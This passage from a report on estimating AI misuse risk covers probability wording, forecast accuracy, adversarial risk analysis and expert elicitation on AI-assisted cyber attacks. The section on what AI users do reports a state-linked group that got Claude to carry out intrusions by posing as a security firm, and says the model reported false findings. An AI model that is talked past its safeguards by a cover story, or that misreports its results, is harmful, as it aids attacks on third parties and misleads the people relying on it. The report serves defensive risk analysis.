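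The task was simpler than real intelligence work. It supplied all the hypotheses, so ACH could not help participants think of ones they had missed, and a fictional truth serum ruled out deception. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a hard one. Their argument is reasonable for weighing evidence but less convincing for generating hypotheses, which is where the Matsumoto police went wrong. Threat modellers could use the matrix to check that they have considered several explanations, then calculate the probabilities separately.

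### Words for probabilities

Intelligence reports often express probability in words such as "likely" or "a realistic possibility". *Value of Precision* (2017) describes how the US Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. They put the chance of success at about 30% but told President Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable.

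Even analysts who sign the same text can disagree about its meaning. Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's estimates office, helped write a 1951 estimate that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent meant a probability of about 65%, but when he asked his colleagues, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

The American and British governments now attach numbers to a fixed list of terms.

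| US term | Range | UK term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

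A scale that defines probability words helps only if readers use it. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, found that Canadian forecasts lost a substantial part of their accuracy if readers relied on their own interpretations of the words, and they recommend giving numerical probabilities.

Even the official ranges are too wide for a threat model. If a successful attack would cost $10 billion, "very unlikely" on the American scale covers expected losses from $500 million to $2 billion. The scale also has no term for one chance in a thousand, so an analyst who must use it to describe an attack that rare will overstate the probability at least tenfold.

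### The accuracy of intelligence forecasts

Few agencies check their forecasts against events, but one Canadian unit attached numerical probabilities to its judgements for years. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 of the unit's forecasts from 2005 to 2011. Fifteen analysts in the Middle East and Africa division wrote them for senior officials. A typical forecast gave a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Another gave a nine in ten chance that distrust would keep a country and an armed group from turning a relationship of convenience into a stronger alliance.

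The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074. Always forecasting the overall rate at which the predicted events happened would have scored 0.240. The analysts were somewhat underconfident, especially on harder and more important questions. Managers and colleagues reviewed the forecasts, so the score measures the organisation's performance more than that of the 15 individuals.

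The researchers excluded forecasts with ambiguous outcomes, which made up about a fifth of the numerical forecasts, and forecasts that used words like "could" without a number. Counting the ambiguous outcomes as partly right or unknown raised the Brier score to 0.090, and assigning a 50% probability to the forecasts without numbers raised it to 0.097. The exclusions therefore explain little of the good result.

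Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, object that many of the questions may have been easy. The outcome was due within a year for 96% of the forecasts, and more than half of the forecasts earned a nearly perfect score. The coders rated difficulty after they knew what had happened, which makes any question look easier. Tetlock and Mellers also point out that the Brier score treats a missed catastrophe the same as a false alarm, so an analyst could miss a world war and still have an excellent record.

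The study's results are encouraging about specialists who follow the same governments and armed groups for years, but they provide little evidence about AI misuse. A baseline score of 0.240 means the predicted outcomes came true about 40% or 60% of the time, whereas modellers want to estimate the probability of attacks that may have a one in a thousand chance. The researchers also excluded conditional forecasts, such as what a group would do if it gained a certain capability, and most questions about uplift take that form.

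Mandel and Barnes corrected the underconfidence by moving each forecast to a more extreme value. Their rule changed 90% to 100% and 10% to 0%. This improved calibration on their questions, but a modeller who applied it to a 10% chance of attack would conclude that the expected harm was zero.

### Objectives from proxies

Analysts cannot interview a terrorist leader about his priorities and expect honest answers. Ralph Keeney made this argument in 2007, and Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) cite it in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* as a reason why ordinary elicitation may work badly for adversaries' beliefs and preferences. One alternative is to interview proxies who know the group well enough to answer as its members might.

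In 2010, Gregory Keeney and Detlof von Winterfeldt set out a procedure for identifying a group's objectives, using al-Qaeda as their example. The analyst collects the group's aims from its own statements and from experts, then asks why the group would want each one. The group might attack an airline to damage an economy, for example, and want that damage in order to drive foreign troops out of the Middle East. The analyst keeps asking until reaching something the group values for its own sake, which is a fundamental objective. The aims that serve it are means, which the group could replace with others.

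The distinction helps analysts predict how attackers will respond to defences. A group that attacks airlines to cause economic damage may turn to ports once airports become too hard to attack, while a group that has made airliners a symbol may keep trying to attack them.

Johannes Siebert, von Winterfeldt and Richard John applied the approach to ISIL in 2016 and analysed its leaders and followers separately. The leaders wanted to establish and govern a caliphate and extend its religious law. The followers' objectives were more personal and included religious fulfilment and a fighter's life. A modeller who assigned the leaders' aims to a lone sympathiser would probably overestimate that person's patience and interest in strategy.

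Proxies can share the same mistake, particularly if they have all read the same propaganda. The analyst can ask some of them to work only from the group's actions and others only from its statements, then compare the two lists of objectives. A forecast also requires the attacker's options and beliefs, which adversarial risk analysis combines with the objectives to produce a probability of attack.

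### Role-playing

Another approach is to give people the adversary's role and see what they do. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared role-playing with game theorists' predictions and unaided judgement in a series of experiments. Participants received disguised descriptions of real conflicts and a short list of possible decisions. Role-players, mostly students, acted out the conflict in groups until they reached a decision, which counted as the group's forecast. The game theorists and another set of students chose the decision they thought most likely.

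*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) combined five of the original six conflicts with three new ones. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts, with the omitted conflict in the last row.

| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and the government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
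| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker and supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria over river water, 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average of the eight** | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |
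| Drug company and an unsafe drug | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |

Before seeing any results, 77 academics, students and practitioners expected the game theorists to be right about half the time and role-players to be right 40% of the time. Green suggests role-playing works because it recreates the pressures of the conflict, which an outside observer has to imagine. Someone who only reads about a negotiation may overlook how each offer changes the next.

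Critics of the 2002 study suggested that its conflicts might have been unsuited to game theory. Green chose the three new conflicts to match problems on which game theorists had published forecasts, and the game theorists did better on these, with 39% correct compared with 26% on the earlier five. Role-players still scored 63%. Green left the drug company conflict out of the combined results because the two sides never interact. It is the only conflict in which the game theorists beat the role-players, but including it would raise the game theorists' average only to 37%, still far below the role-players' 63%.

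The game theorists may also have had little reason to try hard. Green contacted 558, and the 21 who supplied forecasts were unpaid and spent about 40 minutes on each conflict. But those who spent longer were no more accurate, nor were those with more experience. Subject experts would be a more relevant comparison for threat modelling. According to Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, experts who used no formal method were right about a third of the time, and forecasters who systematically compared each conflict with similar past ones were right 45% of the time.

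The larger difficulty is that the results may not apply to attackers. None of the nine conflicts involved terrorists or criminals, and students can probably imagine being a nurse more easily than being a member of an apocalyptic sect. Role-playing also needs a few identifiable parties and a short list of choices. It might predict whether a gang that has locked a hospital's computers will accept a lower ransom, but not how many novices will attempt an attack next year. Even if nine out of ten groups choose to attack, the probability of an attack is not necessarily 90%, because all ten groups worked from the same description.

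### What AI users do

Many would-be attackers type their requests into an AI developer's own system, which gives developers a source of evidence that earlier intelligence analysts lacked. Goldstein and Sastry place this evidence last in a three-stage framework for judging whether people will use an AI system for a given malicious purpose. At the plausibility stage, testers check whether the system can do the task. At the performance stage, researchers measure how well, how reliably and how cheaply it does so compared with other tools, since a criminal has no reason to use a model worse than a search engine. The observed-use stage covers what people do with the system.

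At that last stage, Goldstein and Sastry suggest recording what people use the model for, who they are and how often they use it. Testers might expect terrorists to use a model to design a chemical weapon, but find them using it to plan travel and timing. They might also find that the people asking about chemistry work for a poorly equipped state. One question from one person means much less than repeated questions from dozens of groups, especially if the follow-up questions suggest that someone has started work offline.

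Anthropic's report of November 2025 describes the best-known case. The company detected a group, which it judged with high confidence to be working for the Chinese state, using its Claude model against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. The operators told the model that they were testing defences for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions. The model also reported false findings, such as login details that did not work.

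The report gives strong evidence that at least one well-resourced group was willing to hand much of an operation to a commercial model, despite the risk that the developer would notice. It gives weaker evidence about uplift, because it doesn't show how many of the same targets the group would have broken into with its usual tools. The share of the work the model did doesn't tell us how much it changed the group's success rate. Some outside security researchers also complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to check the account.

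Reports on other actor classes in 2025 emphasised different effects of AI. In August, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, work that might once have needed a team. OpenAI said in October that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024 and that attackers were mostly using AI to speed up familiar methods. The two accounts are compatible, since attackers can make more attempts when a familiar method becomes faster and needs fewer people.

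A developer can monitor only the systems it runs. Someone who downloads a model and uses it on a private computer leaves no prompts for the developer to read, so Goldstein and Sastry suggest looking for traces in leaked chat logs, on criminal forums and in interviews. If attackers split a task between several accounts or companies, each part may also look harmless. Even when a developer detects misuse, it may know the internet address but not the person behind it.

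Detection rates also differ between actor classes. In the invented case of the electricity company, records of past investigations might contain 80 gangs and five state agencies. That ratio is a sensible starting point for judging who is behind the next account the developer catches, but not for estimating how many attackers of each kind exist. If the developer catches eight in ten gangs and one in ten state agencies, the 85 recorded cases represent a total of 100 gangs and 50 agencies, including those it missed.

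Developers choose which cases to publish and may favour their successes, as participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop feared. They may also have good reasons to withhold a case, such as a police investigation or a method that others could copy. They could still publish the number of confirmed cases in each actor class, the share they describe in detail and their selection rules. A panel could then treat the published cases as a sample with known gaps when it estimates how many groups are trying to misuse AI.

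## Adversarial risk analysis

Records of misuse show what some attackers have done. A defender choosing between safeguards also needs to know how attackers would respond to each one. Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) derives the probability of an attack from a model of the attacker's decision. The analyst describes what the attacker might want and believe, including the uncertainty about both, and calculates how often such an attacker would go ahead.

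### Differences from risk analysis and game theory

Attackers respond to defences, so the probability of an attack differs between the defences an analyst is comparing. Ordinary risk analysis misses this because it gives an attack a fixed annual probability, as it would a burst pipe.

Game theorists model the attacker's choice, usually by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. They normally assume common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, object that this assumption is often unrealistic, that a game can have several equilibria with no clear way to choose between them, and that people often don't behave as the theory predicts. They also think game theory leads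 to advice that is expensive to follow, because it assumes an opponent who will do the most damage possible. They concede that none of these objections is decisive. In a Bayesian game, for instance, players can be unsure what type of opponent they face, although the probabilities of the types must still be common knowledge.

In ARA the analyst takes one side, usually the defender's, and looks for that side's best choice. The analyst doesn't have to assume that the attacker knows the defender's beliefs, or that the two sides reach an equilibrium. ARA also requires experts to answer fewer questions. *Insider threat modeling* (Joshi, Rios and Rios, 2019) calculates that a basic game with n players who act at the same time requires n − 1 probability distributions in ARA and n × (n − 1) in Bayesian game theory, which is 4 instead of 20 for five players.

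Banks and colleagues show that ARA and a Bayesian game give the same best defence if the attacker sees the defence before acting. In that case, ARA contributes a practical way to set the probabilities of the attacker types. The answers can differ if both sides act without seeing the other's choice.

### The algorithm

Suppose a company wants to know whether a criminal group will attack its network. The analyst works through five steps.

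1. Draw the group's decision problem: its options, the possible outcomes, and what it knows when it chooses. The simplest version has two options, to attack or to do nothing.
2. Put probability distributions on the group's utilities (numbers for how much it values each outcome) and on its beliefs, such as its own estimate of the chance of success. The information can come from intelligence reports, technical experts or proxies who know such groups.
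3. Draw one set of values at random from these distributions, and find the option with the highest expected utility for a group with those values. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Read off the attack probability. If attacking was the best option in 700 of 10,000 draws, the probability is 7%.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each defence the company could adopt, add the company's own estimates of success and harm, and choose the defence with the lowest expected loss.

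The calculation uses two estimates of the probability that an attack succeeds. The group decides whether to attack based on its own estimate, which may be wrong, while the company's estimate is used to calculate the expected loss from an attack.

ARA requires far more computation as the number of targets grows. In *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models*, El-Amine (2021) counts the calculations needed when a defender and an attacker each divide their resources between several targets in steps of 10%. An exact solution takes about 1.2 million calculations with two targets, 4 billion with three and 10 quadrillion with five. El-Amine offers a faster approximation, and describes most examples in the ARA literature as "toy" ones. The most extensive example El-Amine found was an analysis for a railway operator worried about pickpockets and fare evaders. The operator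 could choose from many security measures, but its adversaries had only two options, to steal or not to steal.

### A worked example

Suppose the group would gain $400,000 from a successful attack and lose $600,000 in arrests and ruined equipment from a failed one. If it cares only about money and would neither gain nor lose any by doing nothing, attacking pays when 400,000 × p is greater than 600,000 × (1 − p), where p is its perceived chance of success. This is true when p is above 0.6, so the group's required success probability is 0.6.

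The company does not know either number exactly. If its uncertainty about the difference between them follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the simulation has a shortcut:

chance of acting = 1 − Φ((required success − perceived success)/σ)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. Gomez and colleagues print the variance, σ², in the denominator, but it should be the standard deviation, σ.

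With a required success of 0.6, a perceived success of 0.3 and a σ of 0.2, the gap is 1.5 standard deviations and the chance of acting is about 7%. If an AI model raises the group's perceived success to 0.5, the gap shrinks to 0.5 standard deviations and the chance of acting rises to 31%.

| Situation | Perceived success | Required success | Chance of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.3 | 0.6 | 7% |
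| AI makes the group more confident | 0.5 | 0.6 | 31% |
| AI makes failure less costly | 0.3 | 0.5 | 16% |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

The second row does not require the group to have become more skilled, so AI can change intent through confidence alone. Suppose 1,000 potential attackers match this description and 2% of real attempts succeed. Expected attempts rise from 67 to 309, and expected successes from about 1.3 to 6.2. If poor AI advice halved the real success rate, expected successes would still be about 3.1, more than twice as many as before. In that case, an uplift study that measured only skill would find that the model made attackers less capable and would miss the increase in harm.

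The opposite effect is also possible. A group that overrates its chances might consult an accurate model, learn how hard the attack is, and give up.

The 7% may mean that attackers differ and 7% of them are confident enough to act, or that they are all alike and the analyst sees a 7% chance that they all act. The expected number of attempts is 67 in both cases, but in the second case the most likely number is zero and the worst is 1,000.

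The result also depends heavily on σ. With a σ of 0.1, the same rise in confidence increases the chance of acting from 0.1% to 16%, more than a hundredfold. With a σ of 0.4, the chance goes from 23% to 40%, which is less than double. Experts must therefore estimate not only what a hidden group believes, which is already difficult, but also how far off that estimate could be. For a rare attack, the estimate of the error can matter more than the estimate of the belief.

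The last step is to choose a defence. Suppose the group has access to AI, the company puts the real chance of a successful attack at 20%, and a successful attack would cost the company $50 million. Each defence costs $1 million. Any defence the group can see lowers the group's estimate of its chance of success from 50% to 40%.

| Defence | Chance of attack | Real chance of success | Expected loss, including the defence |
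|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 20% | $3.1 million |
| Stronger network, kept secret | 31% | 10% | $2.5 million |
| Publicised monitoring that stops no attacks | 16% | 20% | $2.6 million |
| Stronger network, publicised | 16% | 10% | $1.8 million |

An analyst who fixed the chance of attack at 31% would see no benefit in publicity and reject the monitoring as a waste of $1 million.

Visible defences can also provoke attacks. Joshi and colleagues study employees who attack their own organisation and cite research suggesting that controls can make staff feel distrusted. Resentful staff may ignore security rules, which makes an insider's attack more likely to succeed. In the company's calculation, such a control could raise the chance of attack as well as lower it.

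### Uncertainty about how the attacker reasons

The example assumes that the group maximises its expected utility. This assumption concerns what Banks and colleagues call concept uncertainty, which is uncertainty about how the attacker makes decisions. They separate it from aleatory uncertainty, which is about what happens once both sides have chosen, such as whether the malware works, and from epistemic uncertainty, which is about the attacker's aims, beliefs and resources.

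Level-k thinking is one way to represent different styles of reasoning. Suppose a group has attacked an airport before and could now attack either the airport or a port. A level-0 attacker doesn't think about the defender and returns to the airport out of habit. A level-1 attacker assumes that the defender hasn't thought about attackers and has spread the guards evenly, so he picks the target worth more to him. A level-2 attacker expects the defender to guard the airport against a repeat attack, so he goes to the port. According to Banks and colleagues, experiments suggest that people rarely reason beyond level 2 except in highly structured games such as chess.

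An analyst can also combine several accounts of the attacker. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that the attacker is a group that weighs success against cost and has a 7% chance of trying the attack, as in the worked example without AI. She gives a 30% chance to a group that sticks to its old methods and will never try it, and a 10% chance to a committed group that has an 80% chance of trying it regardless of its odds of success. The combined chance of an attempt is 0.6 × 7% + 0.3 × 0% + 0.1 × 80%, or about 12%, and two-thirds of that comes from the committed group, the account she considers least likely.

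ARA can handle attackers who do not maximise utility, because the analyst can give them any decision rule, such as prospect theory, in which people feel losses more strongly than equal gains and give small probabilities too much weight. But someone has to choose the rules and decide what share to give each, and there are few records of how terrorists or criminals reason before an attack. The analyst can also count revenge, obedience to a leader and the wish to be remembered as utilities. But if she infers those utilities from what the attacker eventually did, the model can fit any decision and therefore has no predictive value.

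### An experiment with 96 people

Gomez and colleagues tested whether breaking the adversary's decision into parts improves forecasts. They recruited 96 lay participants in Spain in April 2019 and based part of their pay on the accuracy of their forecasts. The participants considered whether Theresa May would call elections, whether Coca-Cola's chief executive would announce a marijuana-based drink, and whether Rafael Nadal would enter a hard-court tennis competition, each within 30 days.

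For each question, participants first gave the probability that the person would act. They then gave the lowest chance of success at which they thought the person would act, and the chance of success they thought the person really had. Finally, they answered the first question again. They chose all their answers from a scale with steps of 10%.

About 30% of the first answers were inconsistent with the later ones. In 17.7% of cases, participants put the chance of success above the required level but put the chance that the person would act below 50%. In 12.2%, they made the opposite mistake. Nearly 64% of participants were inconsistent on at least one question.

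The researchers then ignored the direct answers and used four rules to calculate new forecasts from the required and perceived success. The table shows each rule applied to the worked example.

| Rule | Chance of acting | Perceived success 0.3, required 0.6 | Perceived success 0.5, required 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict utility maximisation | 100% if perceived exceeds required, 50% if equal, otherwise 0% | 0% | 0% |
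| ARA | 1 − Φ((required − perceived)/σ), with σ = 0.2 | 7% | 31% |
| Ratio | perceived/(perceived + required) | 33% | 45% |
| Logit | e^perceived/(e^perceived + e^required) | 43% | 48% |

The ratio and logit rules come from research on consumers and other people whose choices vary even when their options stay the same. For the ARA rule, the researchers asked participants to rate their own knowledge of the subject on a five-point scale, rather than asking how unsure they were, and assigned a larger σ to those who gave lower ratings.

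The ARA, ratio and logit rules all produced better average Brier scores than direct judgement, with no major difference between the three. Strict utility maximisation did worse, because it turns every small difference in utility into near-certainty and gets the worst possible score whenever it is wrong.

Thinking about the parts also seemed to help the participants themselves. They changed about 30% of their direct answers on the second attempt, and the revisions improved the Brier score by 0.05 on average. That average covers only people who chose to revise, who may have had the most to correct.

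The forecasts were poor in absolute terms. With each of the four rules, about half of the scores were worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Averaging the calculated forecasts of only those participants who had been consistent on all three questions gave a score of 0.194, the same as giving a 44% chance to something that doesn't happen. Part of this improvement probably came from the averaging itself, which helps most sets of forecasts.

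The 288 sets of answers also cover only three events. None of the three happened, so a forecaster who gave each a probability of zero would have scored perfectly. A method that beats direct judgement on these three events might not do so on others, however many people answer.

### Why the result may not carry over to rare attacks

The three successful rules pull many forecasts towards 50%. Someone who gives 90% to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.81, and moving that forecast to 60% improves the score to 0.36. Someone who gives the same event 5% scores 0.0025, and moving that forecast to 35% worsens the score to 0.12. Gomez and colleagues observed that the rules tended to help the worst forecasters and harm the best.

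A useful further test would be to move the direct answers towards 50% by the same amount. If they then scored as well as the calculated forecasts, the benefit would have come from caution, not from thinking about the adversary's decision. The researchers did not report this comparison.

Moving the estimate towards 50% is a serious error for a rare attack. The logit rule never gives less than about 27%, because it assigns a probability of 1/(1 + e) even to an attacker who sees no chance of success and requires certainty. For a $10 billion attack with a true chance of 0.1%, it would put the expected loss at $2.7 billion or more instead of $10 million. Multiplying the utilities by a constant lowers the minimum, to about 0.09% with a constant of 7. The constant would have to be estimated from the behaviour of real attackers, and the three questions in the experiment don't help to estimate it.

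The ARA and ratio rules can give much lower probabilities. But the ARA rule takes its estimate for a rare attack from the far tail of the assumed bell curve, where a small change in σ has a large effect. The experiment gives some support for asking about an adversary's requirements and beliefs as well as the final probability, but it doesn't show that any of these formulas can distinguish a 1% chance of attack from a 0.1% chance.

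### The dispute over US bioterrorism risk assessment

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 biological agents by risk. Dozens of biological weapons experts estimated probabilities for each stage of an attack, including terrorists' choice of target and agent. Analysts combined these probabilities in an event tree, a branching diagram of possible sequences of events, and used computer models to estimate casualties.

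DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method. The council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticised the method's mathematical errors, needless complexity and treatment of terrorist behaviour. In the draft sent to DHS, the review committee wrote that the probability of a terrorist's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The committee advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had fixed the problems.

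Five committee members describe three alternative models in a journal article from the same year, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). In each model, the analyst calculates the action that best serves the terrorists' objectives. They also argue that experts using the DHS method before the attacks of 11 September 2001 would have multiplied several small probabilities and dismissed the danger. This argument is weaker, because any one of thousands of detailed scenarios has a small probability, and the analyst adds them all up to get the total risk. Small probabilities are a problem only if somebody mistakes the risk from one scenario for the total.

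DHS (2008) rejected the main criticisms in a reply to the draft. It argued that intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and decision processes when they gave their probabilities, and that a committee member had agreed in a meeting that this was possible. It also accused the committee of assuming that terrorists know which choices will cause the most harm, when even the US government, after a decade of modelling, could not always predict the consequences of a biological attack. DHS said the models would need the "perceived consequences", meaning what terrorists expect to achieve.

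Both sides had a stake in the debate. Gregory Parnell, who chaired the committee, had been presenting one of the proposed alternatives at conferences. Steve Bennett, who managed the DHS assessment, defended its approach with Barry Ezell and others in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2010. They argued that probabilities of attack, like those of natural hazards, depend on what the assessor currently knows, and that intelligence agencies are among the best sources on terrorists. They saw expert probabilities as a complement to other models.

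ARA partly satisfies both the committee and DHS. It calculates the attack probability as an output, as the committee wanted, and models an attacker who acts on perceived consequences, as DHS wanted. But the distributions it uses still come largely from experts. An official who doubts that analysts can estimate the chance of an attack may also doubt that they can estimate a terrorist's confidence to within 0.2.

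The objection is weaker when analysts rank dangers under today's defences than when they choose between new defences. To choose between defences, an analyst can ask experts for a separate attack probability under each one. This keeps direct elicitation simple and lets the probability vary with the defence, but the number of questions grows quickly. A later National Academies report on nuclear plants accepted this general approach and described expert elicitation as useful for describing how adversaries adapt, but warned that the estimates are subjective and can be very uncertain. The AI cyber-risk models of Barrett and colleagues also treat the numbers of actors and attempts as inputs, so the same objection applies to using them to compare safeguards.

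### Attackers who adapt

Gerald Brown, another member of the committee, and Tony Cox wrote the most forceful reply to Ezell and colleagues. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), they argue that even well-calibrated experts can give defenders bad advice, because terrorists act on their own information, not the defender's.

Publishing an estimate can make it wrong. Suppose experts rank five attacks from most to least likely, and an attacker who has read the ranking avoids the top two as too well guarded and the bottom two as too hard. He chooses the third, so the two attacks ranked most likely have no chance of happening. Another attacker might be so unsure of himself that he tries whatever the experts consider most likely to succeed. Any ranking would then come true, even a random one.

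The factors in the risk product can also depend on an attacker's patience. If the chance of success varies from day to day, evenly between 0 and 100%, a group that attacks whenever the chance is at least 50% will succeed three times in four. A group that waits for at least 90% will succeed 19 times in 20, but will find a suitable day only a fifth as often. An expert who estimates the success rate without knowing which group she is assessing is averaging over two very different plans.

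Past success rates can be misleading when attackers switch between targets or methods. Brown and Cox give this invented record:

| Attackers | Successes with method A | Successes with method B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Each kind of attacker does about twice as well with method B, which looks weak in the bottom row only because ordinary attackers have used it most. A defender who sees only that row will guard against method A. If better defences against A push the elite attackers towards B, the success rate rises. Estimating each actor class separately would show that B works better, provided the defender can tell which class was behind each attack. In practice, 11 attacks would also be too few to establish the elite success rate.

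In a further reply, Brown and Cox say that asking intelligence analysts to allow for terrorists' knowledge may be "worse than useless" when the terrorists know things the analysts don't. That warning is fair for cases like the one in the table. They also claim more broadly, based on Philip Tetlock's earlier research, that expert forecasts of what political leaders and fighters will do tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. The accuracy of the Canadian intelligence forecasts is strong evidence against such a general claim, even if many of the questions were easy.

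Attackers can also do research before they choose. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has 60%, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can spend the whole budget on one attack and cut its deaths to 100,000, or split the budget and cut the deaths from either to 200,000. The attacker wants only to succeed. The table extends their figures to show the expected deaths under every combination. It assumes that research reveals for certain whether an attack would work, and that the attacker picks A if both would.

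| Defence | Attacker does no research | Attacker researches B | Attacker researches both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Concentrate on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Split the budget | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Without research, the attacker picks B, so the defender should concentrate on B. If the attacker can check B first, he has a 40% chance of finding that it would fail and trying A instead, and splitting the budget saves 36,000 more lives. AI could move attackers from the first column towards the others if it helps them test their plans before they commit.

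In Brown and Cox's example, an attacker who can research both options sometimes gives up, which lowers the chance of an attack from 100% to 72%. They suggest that the defender's risk is therefore lowest in this case. But every attack that goes ahead then succeeds, so with no defence the expected deaths rise from 600,000 to 720,000.

Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the defence with the least bad worst case. In the table, that defence is splitting the budget, with at most 144,000 expected deaths. This method is useful when experts would only be guessing how likely each kind of research is, because the defender does not need those probabilities. However, an improbable case can decide the whole policy. In ARA, the analyst would give each column a probability. If only the first two columns were possible, concentrating on B would be the better choice whenever the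 chance that the attacker does no research was above 37.5%. A panel would then only need to judge whether that chance is above or below 37.5%, which is easier than estimating the exact probability of an attack.

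## Expert estimates of AI-assisted cybercrime and espionage

The research organisation SaferAI has built the most developed set of numerical models of AI-assisted cyber attack. Its staff include Malcolm Murray, Steve Barrett and several of their co-authors on the cyber-risk models in earlier sections. They ask experts directly how many groups will attack, how often and how successfully, whereas adversarial risk analysis models the attacker's decision. They tried the approach on one step of one attack in March 2025 and published nine full models in December.

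### The malware pilot

The pilot in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) used a scenario in which a criminal gang sends tailored fraudulent emails to a large American company, installs malware and steals data or money. The experts estimated only the chance that the gang would successfully develop and deploy the malware. Professional forecasters in another study had put that chance at 25% for a gang working without AI.

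To specify how capable the AI was, the researchers picked five Cybench exercises and ranked them by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. For each exercise, the experts assumed it was the hardest one the gang's AI model could reliably solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read about the exercise and answer, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise. They worked in two groups, with colleagues from the same organisation split between them. The table shows each group's average final answer, calculated from the published individual estimates.

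| Fastest human time on the exercise | Group A | Group B | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28.3% | 27.0% | 1.3 |
| 42 minutes | 41.5% | 27.7% | 13.8 |
| 123 minutes | 39.0% | 30.0% | 9.0 |
| 244 minutes | 58.3% | 33.0% | 25.3 |
| 330 minutes | 71.7% | 38.0% | 33.7 |

The average gap is 16.6 points. Group A thought the gang's chance would almost triple from the baseline with a model that could solve the hardest exercise, while group B thought it would rise by about half.

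Their reasons concerned criminals as much as AI. Group A argued that many gangs have weak technical skills, and that a model able to solve hard problems would make up for this. Group B replied, in effect, that an exercise isolates one problem while real malware development involves many connected ones, and that few people know how to use a model well.

Discussion brought estimates within each group closer together but did not close the gap between the groups. On the 244-minute exercise, group A's answers ranged from 40% to 60% before discussion and from 55% to 60% afterwards, while the gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. One member of group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard an exercise was and more about whether it resembled a real network. If SaferAI had used only one group, it would have published a much narrower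 range without knowing that a second group would answer differently.

The pilot was very small. Nine experts attended, two left halfway through, and the researchers excluded two others who had misread the question. The last three rows therefore compare three people with two. Even without any discussion, randomly dividing those five people would have put the three highest answers in the same group about one time in ten. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimate with each exercise because the exercises came in order of difficulty.

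Murray and colleagues concluded that more exercises of this kind would not settle the disagreement. They recommended tests closer to what attackers do, such as uplift studies.

### Nine scenarios

For the December models, Murray and colleagues combined types of attacker, target and method. They kept the combinations that were realistic, historically common and distinct from each other, and where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

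| Attacker | Target | Attack | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Small and medium-sized firms, regional banks | Phishing and altered invoices | Divert a payment |
| OC2 | Clinics, law firms, schools | Data theft with bought passwords | Extortion |
| OC2 | Small and medium-sized firms | Phishing to steal passwords | Sell access to other criminals |
| OC3 | Banks, retailers, telecoms | Flooding a service with traffic | Disruption, sometimes for ransom |
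| OC3 | Small and medium-sized firms | Ransomware and data theft | Ransom of about $100,000 |
| OC3 | Large firms | Ransomware and data theft | Ransom of about $1 million |
| OC4 | Regional electricity company | Sabotage | Be able to cause a local blackout in a future crisis |
| OC4 | Multi-state electricity company | Sabotage | The same on a larger scale, without provoking clear retaliation |
| OC5 | Defence and aerospace contractor | Hidden malware | Steal weapon designs |

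The researchers looked for scenarios in which AI would matter, so the share of the nine scenarios in which risk rises is weak evidence about cyber attacks in general.

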